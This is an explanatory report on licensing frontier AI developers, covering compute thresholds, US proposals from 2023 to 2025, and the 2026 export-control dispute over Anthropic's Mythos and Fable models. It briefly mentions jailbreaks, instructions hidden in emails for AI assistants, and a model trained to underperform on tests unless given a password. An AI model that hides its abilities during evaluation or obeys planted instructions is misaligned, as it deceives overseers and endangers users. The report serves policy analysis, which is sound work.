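# Licensing advanced AI developers and pairing licenses with government incentives

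## What is a license to develop AI, and how does it differ from other rules?

A license to develop AI is government permission that a company must have before it may lawfully train, use or release an AI model. The government can refuse, limit or revoke the license. Most proposals concern frontier models, the general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable models of their day. These cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms producing them at five to ten.

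An American company already needs a license to run a nuclear reactor or sell a vaccine. Since 2023, senators, AI companies and researchers have proposed a similar requirement for frontier AI, but federal law does not yet impose one. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order rules out any reading of it as authority for mandatory licensing.

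Licensing relies on what lawyers call the permit power. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Ruhl and Biber (2014) describe how a legislature first prohibits an activity by statute and then gives an agency discretion to allow it on the agency's terms. The initial ban distinguishes a license from other rules, because a developer without a license breaks the law even if its model harms nobody.

A government permission can be a license even if it is called something else. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how US federal agencies act, counts a permit, certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission" as a license. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of pesticides. Manufacturers "register" them with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves a registration,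 so the registration works as a license.

### The six elements of a license

Suppose a developer called Tarn plans to train a frontier model under a licensing law. The law's trigger determines whether it applies to Tarn, and could be an amount of computation, a level of spending, or a test score. The license's object is what it covers, which could be a data center, a single training run, a finished model, or the company itself. The conditions are what Tarn must do to get and keep the license. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, expects these to include security against theft, tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring once the model is in use.

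Smith considers having the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency decide on license applications, and finds none of them fully suited, partly because most machine learning experts work at companies and universities. Licensing regimes also differ in how much discretion they give the agency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) specifies in detail what a vaccine maker must submit, while agencies that license exports decide more case by case.

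If the agency denies Tarn a license, Tarn can generally ask a court to review the decision, because the *Administrative Procedure Act* treats a denial as an agency action. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that such procedures would protect aggrieved developers well enough even if the First Amendment covers language models. The last element is the penalty, which may be a fine for acting without a license or the suspension or revocation of an existing one. Revocation can be harsher than a fine because it may stop a product that customers already depend on.

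### How other rules would treat the same developer

Legislators have several lighter instruments, and Tarn's position under each is different.

| Rule | What Tarn must do | May Tarn release the model before an official approves? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information about the model, such as its training data and test results | Yes |
| Registration | File details of the model with a regulator | Yes, once it has filed |
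| Auditing | Let an auditor check the model or the company against a standard | Usually; the audit may come later |
| Certification | Meet a standard if it wants the certificate | Yes, without the certificate |
| Liability | Take reasonable care, and pay for harm that its carelessness causes | Yes, at its own risk |
| License | Apply, submit evidence, wait for a decision and keep to the conditions | No |

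In practice the rows overlap. A licensing law would normally require disclosure and audits, and injured people could still sue. Guha and colleagues distinguish licensing from registration by the burden on the company and the regulator's purpose. Registration is close to a "check-the-box" exercise that lets government monitor companies, whereas under licensing the regulator reviews and deliberates before the activity starts. Liability applies after the harm, as Smith points out, and no company can pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets.

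Licensing also demands the most of the regulator, which cannot grant a license without a standard for what is safe enough. Guha and colleagues observe that crash tests imitate real accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate, and its makers may not know the full range of uses when they finish it. Because a registry can operate without a safety standard, the difficulty of setting one is a serious technical reason to prefer a lighter rule until testing improves.

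### Where permission can be required

In Smith's example, Microsoft could need a license for its data centers, and OpenAI could need separate licenses to train a model there and to offer the finished model to customers. A law could also control the company's internal use of the model and its continued operation after release.

Large computing clusters are the easiest of these to find. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance. A cluster license could require physical security and records of who rents the machines. But it would reveal little about any particular model, and if distributed training improves enough, a developer might avoid the license requirement by spreading a training run across many small clusters.

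Requiring permission for the training run is the main way licensing addresses theft. In Smith's example, a competing country steals a frontier model that was trained on a poorly secured cluster. A law that licensed only deployment would not have applied, because nobody had yet tried to deploy the model. The drawback of licensing training is that the model does not exist when the regulator has to decide, so Tarn can offer only plans and forecasts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore suggests a gradual approach in which companies would first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and in time perhaps need approval. Nuclear regulation also has an early check, requiring a construction permit as well as an operating license.

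Tarn might then use the model internally for months, or never release it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that privately deploys a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. Barnett is more concerned with models that speed up AI research, since these can help build dangerous successors. A license required only for release would cover neither case. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act exempts some internal deployment, which widens this gap. Closing the gap would be awkward because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a company, and even testing a model involves running it.

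At release the regulator has the best evidence, namely a finished model and its test results. This is the point at which approval regulation most resembles the approval of drugs, although it can begin much earlier. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full sequence:

1. The developer and the regulator consult before training, and both prepare for a safe and secure run.
2. During training, the regulator writes the requirements for deployment and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets them.
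3. Approval allows deployment in a specified environment.
4. Monitoring for incidents and compliance continues for the life of the model.

*Certified Safe* also concedes that a firm might deploy without approval and that the regulator might fail to write requirements that are both attainable and comprehensive.

How a model is released also affects how much control a regulator keeps over it. If Tarn keeps the model on its own computers and sells access, a regulator can still order it to stop. If Tarn publishes the trained parameters, making an open-weight model, anyone can download and alter them, and a regulator can't recall the copies. Stolen or hidden copies pose a related problem, according to Barnett, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and it may be impossible to verify that every copy is gone.

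Control over continued operation addresses dangers that appear only after release, which Smith thinks likely for many models. Developers also update their models often, and Guha and colleagues ask when an update is large enough to need a new application. The FDA, which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, has begun to explore plans under which one approval covers limited later changes. An AI regulator would need something similar to keep routine fixes from waiting for approval.

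### Compute thresholds

The most common trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains why this measure is attractive: a developer can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it against the hardware, and it has tended to rise with both capability and cost.

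For most current language models the estimate is simple:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text on which it trains. Producing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Working backward to correct the parameters takes about four more, hence the six. If Tarn's model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the sum is

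6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, beyond which the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and its provider must notify the Commission and assess the model's risks. It is below the threshold of 10^26 in SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The formula is rough but usable. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25, and a more detailed count by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only those parameters.

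But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about threefold a year, so a model needing 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a competitor could match Tarn's model after two years with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the European threshold. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would bring the compute needed under the threshold in less than four months.

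Meanwhile, as developers train with more compute, unremarkable models exceed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore cover unremarkable models while missing others that should be covered.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. Barnett wants governments to be able to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model. That aim requires lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, and eventually it would cover clusters too small to monitor. A licensing law needs to state which aim it serves, or the agency will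 have no basis for updating the threshold.

Training compute also leaves out inference, the computation a model performs when it is used. According to *Beyond Training*, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take 10^24 in another that reasons for longer or samples many answers. The paper finds no existing threshold regime that attaches duties to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can build on existing models at low cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model with further training, typically needs less than 1% of the original compute. Training compute can still serve as a first filter, but it is weak as the only test of who needs a license. The EU's AI Act also lets the authorities classify a model below its compute threshold as a systemic risk.

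### Regulating the model or the company

Compute is only one possible trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four kinds: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of the model; the model's performance on tests; and its impact, such as its number of commercial users. Impact is little help before training, when a model has no users.

Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue for regulating the developer. Their illustrative statute would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They do not propose a license as such, and their approach could include anything from transparency duties to supervision as close as that of nuclear plants.

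They first argue that a compute threshold can miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and o1-mini, a far smaller version. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. They also doubt that regulators could settle what to count, such as whether to include failed runs or the computation used to produce synthetic training data. A trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because it would reward developers for not looking for them.

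The larger argument for regulating the company is that many risks don't come from any single model. A developer might protect a valuable algorithm poorly, fail to vet its staff, or combine models that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A rule about the company can cover all of these risks. It also removes the need to decide what counts as a "new" model each time the developer changes something, because the company can report on its systems at regular intervals. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm, with drugs, which mostly stay the same after they leave the factory.

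Ball and Ramakrishnan do not think evasion is a serious obstacle. A developer could split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of seeing through such arrangements, and with so few firms at the frontier the attempt would be obvious. They are more troubled by the objection that the rule would cover too little. If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a small company could build something that helps to make a biological weapon while spending far less than $1 billion. They answer that the leading firms would still need rules of their own, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest. Falling costs therefore undermine a spending threshold too if the aim is to control a particular capability. A company-based license suits the supervision of frontier developers, but less advanced models would have to be dealt with by some rule about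 the models themselves or about access to dangerous materials.

### What an incentive adds

Under any of these designs, Tarn complies because it fears the penalty. An incentive gives it another reason to comply, which could be federal contracts, faster permits, protection from some lawsuits or relief from state laws. With a mandatory license, the benefit may make a developer less opposed to the law, or encourage it to apply early and provide better evidence. With a voluntary certificate, which carries no penalty for staying out, the benefit has to be the main reason to take part. Losing a benefit can also act as a punishment. A company that has built its business around one may feel its loss much as it would a fine, and the *Administrative Procedure Act* lists the "withholding of relief" among sanctions, where relief includes money, exemptions and immunities.

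## What would the licenses proposed from 2023 to 2025 have required?

The American debate about licensing AI developers took shape in Senate hearings in the spring of 2023. In April, Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, told the Armed Services Committee that the country needed a licensing regime, with guarantees of security before companies deployed their models. The idea reached a much wider audience on May 16, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. In written answers quoted in *Certified Safe*, he added that OpenAI supported "pre-deployment risk assessments" as part of licensing. Some critics suspected that OpenAI, a market leader, wanted a barrier against its rivals.

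The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for legislation that September. They wanted an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A licensed developer would have to maintain "risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance, and adverse incident reporting programs". The body could audit applicants and would run a public database of models and the harm they caused.

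These conditions concern the programs a company runs rather than how its model performs. A developer could have a thorough testing program and still produce a dangerous model, and the framework did not specify which test results would justify refusing a license. Later proposals differ mostly in how they address that omission.

### The argument for acting before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published that summer, made the fullest early argument. Its 24 authors included academics, lawyers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

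The proposals start from the difficulty of knowing what a model can do. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Language models have suddenly become able to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi. Nobody can test a model on every possible task, and users keep finding new abilities after release, so testing beforehand cannot reveal everything it can do. For example, asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and connecting it to a search engine or calculator can improve them further.

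Other researchers dispute the sudden jumps and attribute them to the way tests are scored. *Certified Safe* treats this dispute as secondary because developers test only at intervals and with imperfect tests, so they can miss a new ability even if it grows gradually.

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model must then stop people from using it, and Anderljung and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably. Users find wordings that get around a model's refusals, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read. Often the same ability has good and bad uses. A model that writes advertising copy can also write propaganda, and the developer cannot tell while building it which one people will use it for. Safeguards also need to work against dangers that the developer has not yet discovered.

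The last step concerns copying. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could misuse a model than could make one. When Meta gave researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model that February, users posted them publicly within a week. Competitors can also catch up independently. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had developed Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 on many tests. A thief might also take a model before its developer releases it.

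Anderljung and colleagues conclude that rules for particular uses of AI, such as policing or power grids, would leave some of the most serious risks uncovered, because a criminal using a stolen model, for example, would not be working in a regulated industry. They therefore want government to act during development as well as at release. Among the ways of making developers meet safety standards, they expect voluntary certification to be too weak. A regulator with the power to fine would be stronger, but would punish violations only after they happened. A license would let the regulator step in beforehand, and they suggest that it might need to cover development as well as release. Two American precedents for regulating dangerous work at the research stage are the special certificates for experimental aircraft and the registration of laboratories that hold certain pathogens.

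The argument supports checks before release more strongly than it supports licensing. A law could require tests and security before release and fine companies that skipped them, without requiring an official to approve each model. Fast copying also limits what refusing a license can achieve. If a competitor is seven months behind the leader and outside the regulator's reach, denying the leader a license may delay a dangerous ability by only seven months.

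### Why licensing remained an option

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing was warranted "only" for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They did not think the models of 2023 had reached that point, and feared that licensing them would burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

Regulators also had no robust set of tests for dangerous abilities, and the authors had no definition of a frontier model precise enough for a statute. Some wanted to define it by its potential for danger, others by whether it advanced what AI could do. They suggested 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which no model had then reached, as a possible starting point. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted the same figure, but only to require reports.

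They also worried that premature rules might lock in poor standards, and that regulators with too little expertise could come to depend on the companies they supervised. Licensing might also concentrate power in the licensed companies, or give a government power it could abuse. Public opinion was less of an obstacle. In a January 2022 poll they cited, 52 percent of Americans supported having a regulator like the FDA approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey found 70 percent support.

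Their case for licensing therefore becomes stronger as models become more dangerous and as tests improve. But danger could grow faster than the ability to measure it, and a government could then find licensing justified before it can license developers well.

### One model's path to approval

*Certified Safe*, published in August 2024, works out the procedure in the most detail. It imagines a Federal AI Administration within the Energy Department, which would handle any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 FLOP. Tarn's first model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be exempt. Suppose that Tarn now plans a successor with 1 trillion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

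6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Tarn consults the agency informally while the design is still changing, then reports how much computation it intends to use. A smaller project would normally leave the process at this point, but the agency could keep reviewing one with an unusual design. For Tarn's model, the agency appoints a board of senior officials and independent machine learning experts to decide whether the project may pass each later stage.

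Next Tarn applies for permission to train. It submits:

- the model's full design, its training data and the planned release
- a timetable for training and the computation each part will use
- forecasts of the model's test scores at set points during training, with margins of error
- the safety measures for the training run
- the data centers it will use and their protection against theft

The board focuses most on the forecasts because they determine how much security Tarn needs. If the board cannot verify the reasoning behind them, it is unlikely to authorize Tarn to begin the run. Tarn has reason to forecast honestly, because it would pay for unnecessary security if its estimate were too high, and the board may interrupt training if the estimate is too low.

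Suppose Tarn forecast that its half-trained model would score between 60 and 70 percent on a biology test, but the model scores 85 percent. Tarn must revise its remaining forecasts. If it now expects a much more capable model, it must also strengthen its security and safety measures. The board can stop the run in an extreme case, such as when the model already matches the best in the world after a third of its training and is expected to improve substantially.

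While the model trains, the agency and Tarn prepare for the decision on release. The agency leads work on a "certification basis", which lists every requirement the model must meet, and Tarn plans experiments to show that the model meets them. The aviation rules that inspired this list are precise. For instance, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the runway. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Similarly, if Tarn's model could browse the internet on its own, the agency might require proof that it obeys the files that specify which parts of a website automated visitors may access.

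Tarn then runs the experiments and sends in the results as they arrive. The agency has full access to the model, including its parameters, and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling Tarn which ones. It can also add its own private tests.

If the model appears to fail a requirement, the board can ask for more evidence or conclude that the model cannot pass in its present form. If the board decides it cannot pass, Tarn may alter the model but must then repeat a large share of the tests. Tarn may instead ask to release the same model more narrowly, perhaps to a few vetted customers, in which case the requirement it failed may no longer apply. *Certified Safe* expects developers to prefer the narrower release, so a refusal would often lead to a more limited release rather than a ban. This is practical, but it could steer models that fail the requirements for wider release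 toward use inside the company, where *Certified Safe* considers violations especially hard to detect.

If the agency grants approval, Tarn receives a document listing how it may use the model, and any other deployment is illegal. Tarn doesn't have to renew the approval regularly. It must keep testing the model as users find new ways to strengthen it, report harmful incidents and admit inspectors. The agency can fine Tarn, or suspend or revoke the approval.

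### What the design takes from drugs and aircraft

Drug regulation provides the historical argument for approval before sale. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the FDA 60 days to object. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required evidence that drugs work.

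*Certified Safe* borrows this system's rule that the maker must prove its case before it may sell. It also suggests charging applicants fees, as the FDA does. Such fees supplied slightly more than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024. But the paper takes most of its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because development follows much the same order for an aircraft as for an AI model: a design, an expensive prototype, tests, release and then years of monitoring. Drug trials have phases that can each take months or years, and the FDA may spend up to 30 days reviewing the plan for a phase before it starts. The AI agency would save time by writing its requirements while the model trains.

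*Certified Safe* cites the safety of American commercial aviation, with two deaths since 2010, as evidence that approval works. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Elsewhere, *Certified Safe* describes how Boeing persuaded the FAA to waive a requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. Aviation therefore shows that approval can coexist with a very good safety record but can also fail badly when the regulator relies on what the applicant tells it.

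The comparison with drugs and aircraft is weakest when it comes to measuring risk. Drug regulators can draw on large trials and more than a century of experience. The FAA can limit the expected casualties from certain hazards of a commercial space launch to 0.0001. Nobody can reliably calculate such a number for most dangers from a frontier model. *Certified Safe* leaves open whether this problem is insurmountable, since a regulator might instead require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

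Writing the list of requirements is a more serious problem. Aviation regulators can learn how aircraft fail from decades of accidents. An AI regulator would have to anticipate harms that have never occurred, and a model might meet each requirement separately but still fail when several problems interact. *Certified Safe* rates both writing a complete list and proving that a model satisfies it as "deep" challenges, which need significant further work before approval can succeed.

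The product might also behave differently during the test. Volkswagen installed software in 11 million cars that reduced their emissions in the laboratory but not in normal driving. Researchers have shown that a developer could similarly train a model to perform poorly unless it receives a password. Drug regulation offers little help with this problem because a pill can't be designed to act differently during a clinical trial. *Certified Safe* instead suggests verifying how a model was trained and protecting employees who report cheating.

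Reviews could also be too slow. The FDA reduced its median review time for new drugs from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but *Certified Safe* estimates that no company's lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year. Even at the FDA's improved speed, a review could use up nearly all of a developer's lead. The proposal could start by requiring approval only before release, then add permission to train once models become more attractive to thieves. That would shorten the process but give up the early protection against theft.

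### Stricter rules and a more gradual path

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a model bill called the *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act*, which never advanced beyond a draft. It would have created a federal agency, sorted AI systems by level of concern, and required permits for the more dangerous ones.

ControlAI, a campaign group, went further in *A Narrow Path* that October, calling for a 20-year ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and licenses for advanced AI work below that level. *Certified Safe* would in principle allow any model to be approved on good enough evidence, whereas ControlAI's plan would not allow a prohibited system whatever the evidence. The regulator would have to recognize in advance which projects might lead to superintelligence, though it would not have to decide how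 safe a superintelligence must be. A national ban would do little about projects abroad, so the plan depends on international agreement. No government has adopted the plan.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a September 2024 paper by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, describes a slower route. Belfield starts from duties that governments were then introducing and tightens each one as models become more dangerous. The rules on training runs would go from requiring advance notice, to requiring a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe (like those that builders of nuclear plants submit), to requiring prior approval. The regulator would refuse a run if it could not be assured that the risks were low enough.

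The other duties would become stricter over the same period. Companies would first describe their security and later meet fixed standards. That would be a large change, because by Belfield's account no AI company in 2024 could reliably stop criminal hacking groups or disloyal employees. Data center owners would first report the size of their facilities and later accept audits. An auditor might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. Independent testers would check the developer's own test results before a model's release, and a regulator could eventually require more tests or safeguards before approving it.

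Belfield's proposal would also give companies a reason to cooperate, because only those that accepted oversight could accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. The incentive is strong while chips are scarce and frontier training needs huge numbers of them. Belfield concedes that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case.

A gradual path lets regulators gain experience before they have to refuse anyone a license. It can also stop at any step or be reversed. In the United States, the first step depended on Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

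### The senators' 2025 bill

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing program for advanced AI. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market. They could also have to hand over code, parameters and training data on request, according to PolicySoup's summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The program would have to start within 90 days of enactment, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

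For a large developer, the fine matters less than whether the department could keep a model off the market after a bad test. Chemical Facility Security News, in its *Review* (2025), notes that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers or their systems. The department would send Congress yearly recommendations for federal oversight and would receive no new money for the work. The blog nevertheless calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme", because developers must provide information or face penalties, and predicts that it would grow into active regulation.

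On that reading, the bill requires testing but not government approval, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release its model even after alarming results. The senators had moved from general conditions on companies to tests of particular models. This change would give the government better evidence but leave the decision about dangerous models to a later law. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had made no recorded progress by June 2026, although Senator Blackburn's office later included a program of the same name in a broader draft.

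The table compares the two Senate proposals and the three research designs on five of the six elements of a license. None of them develops its own procedure for the sixth element, appeals, so an American developer that was refused a license would probably rely on the general right to challenge an agency's decision in court.

| Proposal | Trigger | Object | Main conditions | Who decides | Penalty | What became of it |
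|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Advanced general-purpose models; high-risk uses | Developer | Risk management, testing, data governance, incident reports | New oversight body | Enforcement by the body; lawsuits | Not enacted; the senators introduced a narrower bill in 2025 |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Potential for severe danger; perhaps 10^26 FLOP | Release, possibly development | Risk assessment, outside scrutiny, security | Left open | Fines or loss of license | Remained one option among several |
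| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Planned training above 10^26 FLOP | Training and release | Verified forecasts, security, proof that each requirement is met | Proposed federal AI agency | Fine, suspension or revocation | Not enacted |
| Belfield's gradual path, 2024 | 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | Training, data centers and release | Safety argument, security, independent tests | National regulator | Halted runs, sanctions, loss of access to chips | Not enacted; its US starting point was revoked in 2025 |
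| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Compute threshold | Release | Take part in testing and supply materials | Energy Department tests, but has no clear power to reject a model | At least $1 million a day | In committee, with no recorded progress by June 2026 |

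## Has the United States begun licensing models without a licensing law?

None of the proposals from 2023 to 2025 became law. But in June 2026 the federal government used an export statute to make one company withdraw its newest models, and asked another to hold back a launch. Critics call this de facto licensing, because developers seem to need government consent that no AI law requires. The label fits those two interventions fairly well, but it is harder to apply to the review scheme that the White House finished in August, because the White House has not published it.

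### From Mythos to the June order

In April, Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic judged existing safeguards insufficient for a public release. It gave access to only a handful of organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

The administration had boasted of removing rules for AI developers, but by early May its officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to review new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model before release but have no power to block it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements that let federal evaluators test their models before release, and in May the Commerce Department added agreements with Google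 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

President Trump dropped one draft order, which would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to build a review process within 60 days:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
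2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The order applies based on a test of a model's abilities, while most earlier proposals relied on training compute. Testing ability is a closer measure of danger, but the order as written would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

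The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### How export law took two models off the market

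On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5, with strong safeguards against use for hacking, went to the general public. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Export law lets the department require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose the requirement without first publishing a rule, by privately informing a company in a letter that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials have used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment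 to particular customers in China.

Lutnick's letter was far broader. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on another that applies when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

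The restriction applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A developer could fix this by finding a way to verify nationality. It could then have kept serving American customers, although it would still have lost its foreign market.

The department had never used the law this way. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export if the underlying code and technology stay where they are. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for basing a worldwide restriction on a risk that the regulations tie to a few countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

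The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

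Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

### What Anthropic agreed to

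The department relaxed the restriction in stages. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 the department lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

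Lutnick set out the terms in a letter seen by Reuters and summarized in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restriction if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

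Anthropic's own account is more specific. It promised to:

- give government partners early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them
- investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and tell the relevant officials
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. With the classifier, Fable 5 also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong,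 the shutdown is harder to justify.

Some of these promises continued work Anthropic was already doing. Still, a dispute about one jailbreak in one product led to duties that extend to models Anthropic has not yet built. A company-based license would impose similar conditions, but the company would know them before it released anything.

### The request to OpenAI

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, but OpenAI received no legal order to do so. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

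On June 26 OpenAI gave around 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. OpenAI released the model a day later, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

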